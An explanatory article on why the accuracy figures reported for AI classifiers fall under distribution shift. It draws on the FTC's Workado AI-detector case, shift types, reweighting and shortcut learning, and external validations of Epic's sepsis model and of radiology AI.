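# Stated AI accuracy under distribution shift: why the figure stops holding and how people respond

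## What a stated accuracy promises

Developers of AI systems that classify or predict things (whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a person or a machine wrote an essay) usually publish an accuracy figure. This *stated accuracy* is the share of correct answers that a developer or seller reports. Developers usually measure it on a *held-out test set*, examples kept out of training so that the model cannot score well by memorising answers. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data, but users bring their own cases. When those cases differ from the ones used in training and testing, the difference is called a *distribution shift*, and the share of correct answers often falls. Researchers study how far it falls and how users, who have often seen the stated accuracy, decide how far to follow the system's advice.

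### The Workado case

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2025), the company's website promised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard, GPT-4 and other systems. The tool colored sentences in a customer's text red, orange or green, where red meant that the passage "reads very robotic". Between September 2023 and August 2024, Workado sold unlimited use for $49 a month, mainly to advertisers, marketers, students and other writers.

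Workado's tool used a free model from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Sivesind and Winje, had posted it there as part of their bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written text in academia, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (2023). They trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT. On the page that accompanies the models, they report an accuracy of 98.2% on text of that kind.

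The students also tested the model on other writing and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written text from outside academia was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text in non-academic material. Workado promoted the tool for marketing copy and other plain prose but never tested it on any, relying instead on the result for abstracts.

When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and the head of its consumer protection bureau compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and overall accuracy is 74.5% at best. If AI wrote half of the test material and both figures come from the same test, the model must have labelled about 96% of the human-written text correctly. The tool was close to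 a coin toss for a user who wanted to know whether a detector would flag her AI-written copy, but not for a user who submitted only her own prose.

The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none after a public comment period, and issued it on 21 August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows the company to make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Workado must keep its test data and records, including its reasons for thinking that the data suit "the expected use cases". It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. Most of the order runs for 20 years. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined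 because it said the ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the conduct. The order sets no minimum accuracy and lets Workado keep selling the detector.

### One product, three accuracies

The tool's stated accuracy was 98.3%. Its *accuracy in use* is the share of correct answers on the cases that a given group of users actually brings, and nobody measured that for Workado's customers. The 74.5% is only the nearest stand-in. The students' page mentions one source of non-academic text, introductions to Wikipedia articles, with machine-written versions from GPT-3, an older model than ChatGPT. If the 74.5% came from that material, both the type of writing and the AI that produced it had changed, and the result cannot show how much of the drop came from each. A sales page written by Claude is even further from the students' original test, and so is a verdict on a single sentence, because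 the students scored the model on whole abstracts.

Accuracy in use also varies between groups of users, so it isn't a fixed property of the product. An agency that submitted only its own AI-generated drafts might have got correct verdicts about half the time, while a novelist checking her own chapters on the same day might have got them nearly every time.

Neither would have known these percentages. A user has only *observed accuracy*, the share of correct answers she has seen for herself, and it may rest on very few cases. Suppose a copywriter tries the detector on ten passages that she knows came from ChatGPT, and the true chance of a correct verdict on each is 53.2%. On average she will see five or six correct verdicts. But about one such copywriter in twelve will see at least eight, and could fairly conclude that the advertisement was exaggerated but not absurd. Measuring observed accuracy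 also requires knowing the right answers. A teacher who runs a class's essays through the tool never finds out whether most of its verdicts were right.

### The condition that comes with the figure

A stated accuracy holds for cases that arise in the same way as the test cases. Sellers rarely print this condition next to the number. With that condition included, the students' result would be 98.2% accuracy on research abstracts, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT.

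Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, defines distribution shift formally. Let *x* be the input (here a piece of text) and *y* the right answer (human or AI). The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination of input and answer occurs in a set of cases. Distribution shift means that P₁(*x*, *y*) ≠ P₂(*x*, *y*), where 1 stands for the test data and 2 for the data in use. This includes changes in the mix of inputs, the frequency of each answer, or the right answer for a given input. Accuracy is an average over a distribution, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

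The condition is also stricter than it sounds. Groh recounts that researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, by closely following the original procedures. Models' accuracy still dropped by 3% to 15% on the new images, and neither sampling error nor any obvious change in the pictures appeared to explain it.

Workado's users were much further from the test data than that, and the company could have found this out by reading the students' other results. Research on AI-text detectors has a subtler version of the same problem. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) point out in *Detecting the Machine* that existing benchmarks typically test one type of detector on one dataset under ideal conditions. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) note in *TSM-Bench* that detection benchmarks mostly rely on generic requests, such as writing an article on some topic.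 But Wikipedia editors often use a language model for a limited job like summarising, which tends to produce text closer to human writing. A detector could therefore have an honest, high score on a benchmark of Wikipedia-style articles and still do worse on Wikipedia.

### What a confidence interval covers

Careful developers publish a confidence interval with the accuracy, and a reader might take it as an allowance for surprises in use. It allows for only one kind of surprise, which is luck in sampling. For a test with *n* cases and a measured accuracy *p*, the usual 95% interval is approximately

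*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Sivesind and Winje report testing their best academic model on 3,000 abstracts, which gives its 98.2% accuracy a margin of error of about half a percentage point on either side. Another 3,000 abstracts from the same source would probably have given a similar result. The drop to 74.5% is about fifty times as large as that margin. A larger test would not have helped, because testing on 300,000 abstracts would shrink the margin to a twentieth of a point only for accuracy on abstracts.

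In *New Report* (2026), which announces a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that such intervals can describe. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test. NIST found that some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider interval is the better guide for a buyer, but it does not account for users whose questions are unlike those in the test.

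Formal guarantees have the same limit. Some researchers build systems that may decline to answer, then calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the answers given. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, the bound was 5% in one setting and the observed error rate was about 2%, so the method looks cautious. But the guarantee covers only clean images from the same source as the data used to set it up, and the researchers write that their experiments cannot verify that assumption.

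The experiments in *Available Guardrails* (2026) show what happens when the assumption fails. They include tests on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are out of scope, meaning that the assistant has no function for them. Such requests make up 6.25% of the paper's evaluation pool and 18.18% of the collection's official test set, so the proportion differs even before deployment. When out-of-scope requests reached 30%, precision (roughly, the share of accepted answers that were right) fell to 0.753 for a system that kept its old settings. Correcting exactly for the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

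### Honest figures and false ones

Workado's advertising contained two kinds of wrong statement. The website told customers that the company had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC, that was untrue from the day it appeared, so a change of cases did not cause the error. The advertised 98.3% began as the same kind of measurement as the 98.2% on the students' page, and became misleading when Workado attached it to text that nobody at the company had tested. The students' figure was sound because they kept the test texts apart from the training texts, said what the test texts were and published the less flattering results as well, but it still did not carry over to marketing copy.

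Regulators can forbid false accuracy claims and demand evidence. An honest figure that fails on new cases because of distribution shift is harder to deal with, because the developer may have done everything properly and the user may have no sign that anything has changed. Most experiments on how people respond to distribution shift involve systems whose accuracy was stated honestly.

### From accuracy to reliance

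A drop in accuracy does harm through how people act on the answers. *Reliance* is how often a person follows the AI's advice, and researchers measure it by behaviour, not by reported trust. If a detector flags 20 articles and a magazine editor rejects 18, she has followed its advice 18 times out of 20, even if she says in a survey that she distrusts such tools.

*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, as when an editor rejects an article because the tool flagged it, although the journalist wrote it without AI. The FTC listed this among the possible consequences of detection tools, along with false accusations of cheating against students. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the AI when it is right. A teacher who has heard about those false accusations might ignore a flag on an essay that ChatGPT did write. *Outcome feedback* means learning the right answer after a decision.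 The editor gets it if the rejected journalist sends notes and early drafts to prove that the work was her own, but for most articles the editor will never get any.

When a tool's accuracy falls, behaviour that was sensible can become harmful. Suppose the editor follows 90% of the tool's verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. If the tool is right 98.3% of the time, she acts on about 15 wrong verdicts per thousand articles. If it is right 74.5% of the time, the same behaviour leads her to act on about 230.

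Experiments can test whether real people behave like this editor. People might notice the drop in accuracy, because they catch errors or the cases look unfamiliar, and rely on the system less. They might keep trusting the stated figure after it has stopped being true. If someone warns them that the figure may not apply, they might take more care with doubtful cases, ignore the warning, or start to reject good advice along with bad.

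An experiment's design limits what it can show about how people respond to a stated accuracy. Participants who never saw an accuracy figure cannot keep relying on one. If the cases did not differ from the training data, accuracy may not have dropped, so a finding that participants failed to notice a drop means little. Participants who received no outcome feedback could detect errors only through their own knowledge of the subject, as is true of most people who use such a system at work.

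## How accuracy changes when the cases change

Since accuracy is an average over cases, one can calculate it type by type. Suppose that the cases fall into types, that type *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of them, and that the model answers a fraction *a*ₖ of that type correctly. Then

accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ.

Take an imaginary tool that names skin conditions from photographs. It is right on 95% of common conditions and 60% of unusual ones. If 90% of the test photographs show common conditions, its stated accuracy is

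0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%.

If only 40% of the photographs that users submit show common conditions, its accuracy in use is

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 74%.

The tool's accuracy on each type of case has not changed. The drop of 17.5 percentage points is the change in the mix (50 points) multiplied by the gap between the two accuracies (35 points), so there would be no drop if the tool did equally well on both types. A buyer needs both the 95% and the 60% to calculate the tool's accuracy on her own mix of cases, because she can't do it from the 91.5% alone.

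### Users who ask about hard cases

The mix of cases can change this much even when the patients are the same. Suppose a family doctor sees 1,000 people with skin complaints, 900 with common conditions and 100 with unusual ones, just as in the test. She uses the tool only when she is unsure, which happens with 40 of the common cases and 60 of the unusual ones. The tool gets 38 of the 40 and 36 of the 60 right, so its accuracy is 74%, compared with the 91.5% it would have reached on all 1,000 patients.

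People seem to ask for help when they doubt themselves. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 participants wrote event plans and could request advice from an AI system. They tended to request it when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. Event plans have no single right answer, so the experiment is evidence of when people ask for advice, not of how accurate the advice was.

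If people bring a model just the cases they find hard, its accuracy falls only if those cases are also hard for the model, as they often are. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, sorted the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, one of the smaller models tested, solved 46.8% of the puzzles where all three were correct and 17.8% of those where all three were wrong. But the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong, so someone who brought it only those would still have got mostly correct answers.

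How hard a question is for people can also be a poor guide to how well a model will answer it. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), language models averaged 60% on French trivia questions marked as beginner level and 48% on expert ones. But on the six topics where the models did worst, they scored close to random guessing at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder.

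Users also choose tasks where AI is more likely to help. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants more often wanted AI help on tasks where they later found it useful. Anthropic's *Economic Research* analyses conversations with the company's Claude models from November 2025. It estimates success rates of 78% for managing everyday personal tasks and 61% for software development, based on Claude's own judgment of whether a task succeeded. It notes that if people avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, its success rate in use will overstate its ability across all tasks. Users may also bring harder problems to a better model, so an improvement may not show up in the success rate. Selection can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether users mainly avoid the model's weaknesses or their own.

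### Covariate, label and concept shift

The formula treats the accuracy on each type as fixed. Whether it really is fixed depends on what has changed in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) of inputs and right answers. One can factor this distribution in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*).

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of each input given the answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses these probabilities to define three kinds of shift.

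In *covariate shift*, P(*x*), the distribution of the inputs, or covariates, changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The textbook's example is a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data included no cartoons. The doctor causes covariate shift if she picks patients purely by how their skin looks.

In *label shift*, P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. This is a natural assumption when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Flu is rarer in July than in January, but its symptoms are much the same.

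In *concept shift*, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. This happens when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, or when a translation system moves to a part of the United States where people use another word for soft drinks. Users can also cause concept shift. In the textbook's example, a lender's model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants start wearing Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. The doctor could also cause concept shift unintentionally. If she photographs an ordinary-looking rash only after the usual eczema cream has failed, the kind of photograph that nearly always showed eczema in the test set will show it less often when it comes from her.

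The categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*) / P(*x*), so a change in how common a disease is usually also changes what a given set of symptoms implies. For example, a cough and a fever point to flu more strongly in January. Which category applies depends on which factor an analyst assumes has not changed, and that assumption can't always be checked. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but every label flips, so the shift can't be detected from the inputs alone.

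### A stable accuracy that misleads

Label shift can do damage even when the headline figure survives it. Consider a test for a disease with 90% *sensitivity* (it flags 90% of the people who are ill) and 90% *specificity* (it clears 90% of those who are well). If a share *π* of the people tested are ill, then

accuracy = 0.9*π* + 0.9(1 − *π*) = 0.9,

whatever *π* is. The share of positive results that are right is

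0.9*π* / (0.9*π* + 0.1(1 − *π*)).

Suppose a test is right for 90% of people who are ill and 90% of people who are well. When half the people tested are ill, 90% of its positive results are correct. When 2% are ill, about 16% are correct, because out of 1,000 people the test flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are well. If a clinician has read "90% accurate" and takes each of these positive results to be 90% certain, about five in six will be wrong. A rule that declared everybody in this second group healthy would be 98% accurate, compared with 90% for the test.

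Accuracy stayed constant only because the sensitivity and specificity were equal. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, accuracy rises from 77.5% to 94.3% as the share of ill people falls from 50% to 2%. The share of positive results that are correct falls from 92% to 20%, but someone monitoring only accuracy would conclude that the test was doing better.

Differences in prevalence this large occur in real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. For the imaginary test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, about 82% of positive calls would be correct at Mount Sinai and about 8% in Indiana.

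### What reweighting can correct

If only the mix has changed, there is no need to collect a new test set to find the new accuracy. One can count each test case more or less heavily, according to how common its type is in use. The weight is

*β*(*x*) = P_use(*x*) / P_test(*x*).

Suppose the skin tool's test set had 1,000 photographs, 900 of common cases and 100 of unusual ones. Each common case gets a weight of 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, and each unusual one gets 0.60/0.10, or 6. The tool got 855 common cases and 60 unusual ones right, so the weighted total is 380 + 360 = 740 out of 1,000, or 74%, as before.

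The corrected figure is less certain than the original because it depends mostly on 100 photographs. The 95% margin of error grows from about 1.7 percentage points around the original 91.5% to about 5.8 points around the corrected 74%. Analysts also have to estimate the weights, since real inputs rarely come sorted into two types. Dive into Deep Learning describes a way to do this that doesn't require correct answers for the cases in use. The analyst trains a second model to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then gives large weights to the inputs that model rates as likely to be new. For label shift, the weights depend on how often each answer occurs, which analysts can sometimes infer from the original model's output. For example, if a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 11.6% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 2%, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%.

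Reweighting fails for types of case that the test set lacks. For those cases P_test(*x*) is zero, so the weight would require dividing by zero, and no existing test case can represent them. If 10% of the photographs from a new clinic show conditions absent from the test set, and the rest have the 40/60 mix, the tool's accuracy there could be anywhere from 66.6%, if it gets none of that 10% right, to 76.6%, if it gets all of it right. If half the photographs show absent conditions, the range is 37% to 87%.

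The same limit applies to developers who reweight training data to build a better model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, used US census data to predict whether people had a job. A model trained on data with too many people aged 25 or under was 69% accurate on the general population, and retraining on reweighted data raised this to 80%. When the original data contained only people aged 25 or under, accuracy on the general population was 66%. With no older people to give more weight to, the researchers had to add data from all ages to reach 73%.

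Reweighting also assumes that the right answers have not changed, which is the assumption most likely to be false. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which studies how to carry an estimated effect from one population to another, reports that a visible change in the inputs tends to come with an unseen change in how outcomes depend on them. It proposes using the size of the visible change to judge how large the unseen one might be. This gives a more realistic margin of error but doesn't show what the right answers now are.

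### Shortcuts that a held-out test cannot reveal

Often nobody knows which types of case matter, because the model is using a cue that its developers never thought about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines *shortcuts* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. For example, a model that seems to recognise cows may be relying on the grass around them, and so miss a cow on a beach.

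"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. On pictures where location no longer indicated the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the shapes' location and ignore their appearance.

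The held-out test could not have exposed this. Developers normally create a test set by splitting their data at random, so any cue that predicts the answer in the training half also predicts it in the test half. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location give the same answer on every picture in both halves, so they get the same score. They give different answers only when a star is in the moons' corner or a moon is in the stars' corner. The test contained no such pictures, so their share in the accuracy formula was zero. The location rule gets all of them wrong, and when they make up half of the cases, its accuracy is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%.

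The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows the same thing in medicine. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the held-out images were separated by place, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

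The pooled figure was higher because pneumonia was about 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. A network trained to identify the hospital system did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. Zech and colleagues then varied the prevalence in the training data. When pneumonia was equally common at both places, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one place as at the other, the model's internal score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that differences in prevalence can inflate an internal score, although the researchers could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

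Testing a model on outside data does not always reveal that it relies on shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models trained on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so the models could use almost any difference between the collections as a cue. The researchers warn that external data can contain the same shortcuts, in which case the models pass that test too.

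Newer models that answer questions about medical images can also score well without using the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 configurations of openly available models. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the image, 53.96% without it, and 29.71% with only the answer options. The right option was sometimes longer or more specific than the others, and rewriting the options to remove that cue lowered accuracy by 6.58 points on the affected questions. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that, on questions chosen because they require the image, most of the models it tested beat the 20% expected from guessing even when the image was removed. Not all of this accuracy comes from flaws in the questions, since clinical context can be a legitimate clue. But accuracy that depends on cues in the answer options will not transfer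 to patients' cases, which have no options to choose from.

### Splitting a gap into its causes

When accuracy in use turns out lower than the stated accuracy, the cause matters for the remedy. If *w*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the shares and accuracies in the test and *w*′ₖ and *a*′ₖ are those in use, then

change in accuracy = Σ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ) *a*ₖ + Σ *w*′ₖ (*a*′ₖ − *a*ₖ).

The first sum is the part due to changed inputs, and the second is the part due to changed relations between inputs and answers. Suppose the skin tool moves to a clinic with the 40/60 mix where doctors also apply different diagnostic criteria, so its accuracy is 90% on common conditions and 50% on unusual ones. Overall accuracy is now 66%, 25.5 points below the stated 91.5%. The mix accounts for 17.5 of those points and the criteria for 8.

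The split between criteria and mix depends on which one is changed first. Changing the criteria first, while keeping the test's mix, attributes 5.5 points to the criteria and 20 to the mix. The split also depends on how finely the cases are sorted. If the new clinic's "unusual" conditions are rarer ones, accuracy on that type falls even though the right answers haven't changed. Researchers avoid this problem by working with the whole input *x* instead of a few types. Singh, Xia and colleagues note in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that studies of income and health disparities have long used a version of this method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. That version assumes that the model's average error is a linear function of the inputs, and the newer methods drop that assumption.

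Cai and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts: a larger share of hard cases of a kind the model has seen before, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training. The third part is separate because the relation can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. One of their employment models, trained on people in West Virginia, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated, so two people who looked identical to the model had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

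Reducing one source of accuracy loss can increase another. Cai and colleagues also examined a model that classifies land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and applied to images from 2016 onwards. One training method is designed to make the model represent old and new images similarly. It reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from changed relations between images and land use, and the model was no more accurate on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

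In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues studied census and traffic data, mostly by moving models from one place to another. Where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changes in the relation between inputs and answers accounted for most of the loss in at least four fifths of cases. They suspect the cause is usually missing information, like education in the West Virginia data. They expect the problem to be rarer for images and text, where the input itself contains most of the information needed to answer. AI-text detection may be an exception, because the words on the page don't determine who wrote them. A style that once came almost entirely from people can become typical of a new model, and the correct label for the same paragraph then changes.

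A small average drop in accuracy can also hide a large drop for some cases. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole loss fell on 5% of the patients, accuracy for them would have dropped by 40 points. The paper's method looks for any sufficiently large group whose accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, checks separately for changes in the inputs and in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and then searches for the variables responsible. Experts have to choose the minimum group size and the tolerance in advance, because staff soon learn to ignore a system that raises an alarm over every small difference.

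## How large the drop has been

Most measurements of the drop come from medicine, where researchers test models at hospitals that had no part in building them. They call this *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from a different place, time or population than its developers used. The best-documented case is a tool that warns of sepsis, an extreme response to infection in which organs begin to fail.

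### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. Of the 843 patients it caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the cases where an alert can help most.

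Plain accuracy would have hidden this because sepsis is rare. The model classified 79.6% of stays correctly, while one that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93.4%.

Distribution shift does not explain the whole gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it would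 look good at predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the possible reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere. Because the hospital, the patients and what counted as a correct prediction all changed at once, the fall to 0.63 can't be divided neatly between them.

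The drop extended beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version, covering 11 groups of patients and more than 900,000 people, and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged across nine hospitals from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Every group scored below Epic's range.

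### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems and found 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same places. The new version's results roughly matched the company's figure at two systems and exceeded it at the other two.

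This doesn't prove that the model stays accurate at new sites. All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, so none of them measured the version that Epic trained elsewhere. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises that early scores without a blood count are unreliable. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, though staff still had to treat those patients.

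Sites with similar AUCs still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. Even with the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at each site had sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They calculated the AUC in two ways. The first, the usual method in medical journals, gives each patient a single score. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score in the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, the top of Epic's range. The second goes through the stay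 hour by hour, takes the highest score from the past two hours and checks whether sepsis begins in the next eight. This gave 0.62.

The first method needs hindsight, because nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis. It also discards false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. The hour-by-hour result is closer to what a nurse experiences, because she receives alerts one at a time. On that measure, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers simulated the common hospital practice of silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. They acknowledge that the hour-by-hour result depends on the time windows they chose. Locally tuned versions have done better on similar measures, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 in the four-system study by Wong and colleagues.

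The model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three official definitions. The AUC was 0.94 on the definition behind hospital quality reports, 0.89 on the one used to train the model, and 0.85 on the one designed for public health surveillance.

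About two thirds of those visits were by people the emergency department sent home, who rarely had sepsis. They are easy to rank below the septic patients, so including them raises the overall AUC. Among patients who went from the emergency department to a ward, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall under the same definition. A ward doctor who had read only the overall figure would overestimate how well the model works for those patients.

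### Epic's other tools

The review by Patel and colleagues covers all of Epic's predictive tools that outside researchers had tested by August 2025. It compares Epic's own AUC with the pooled result from external validations.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | External AUC | Patient groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
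| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The drops range from 0.01 to 0.15 for tools that one company built and sold in the same way. Some of the variation comes from whom the outside researchers studied. Researchers tested the tool that predicts death within a year on three groups. Its AUC was 0.71 and 0.73 in the two groups made up only of cancer patients, and 0.82 in the third, which had more than 200,000 people aged 65 or over. Ranking people by their risk of dying is harder when all of them are seriously ill, so part of the fall from 0.89 reflects a narrower group of patients.

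A stable average can also hide large differences between hospitals. The deterioration index's performance barely dropped on average, but its AUC ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID patients to 0.85 at one of the Yale New Haven hospitals. Patel and colleagues warn that this variation means the pooled figure will not describe how a tool performs at any particular site.

### Reviews of medical imaging

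The most cited estimate for medical images comes from a 2022 review by Johns Hopkins researchers, described by Ridley in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* The review covered 83 studies that tested a total of 86 deep-learning algorithms on outside data. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, losing at least 0.10 in AUC.

A newer review is more reassuring about the typical drop, but it includes only six studies. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies of CT and MRI scans from 2022 to 2025 that reported results on both internal and outside data. They screened 318 records and rejected 211 for lacking external validation. The median loss in AUC was about 0.03. For a prostate cancer detector, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

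Small changes in AUC can accompany large changes in the errors a clinic sees. One of the six studies tested a system for finding neck fractures on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so it would wrongly flag 30 of every 100 patients without a fracture instead of 6. A COVID detector's sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4%, while its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. Suleman and colleagues' table doesn't fully support their statement that performance was consistently lower on outside data.

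Accuracy drops partly because a threshold that suits one hospital's images doesn't suit another's. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports how several kinds of neural network, trained on one public collection of chest X-rays, performed on others. Measures that depend on a threshold fell much more sharply than AUC. The network that did best on one collection had a sensitivity of 0.001 and a specificity of 0.999 on another, so it flagged almost no X-rays. The size of the drop depended more on which two collections were paired than on the type of network. A developer therefore can't give a single expected drop for every hospital alongside the stated accuracy.

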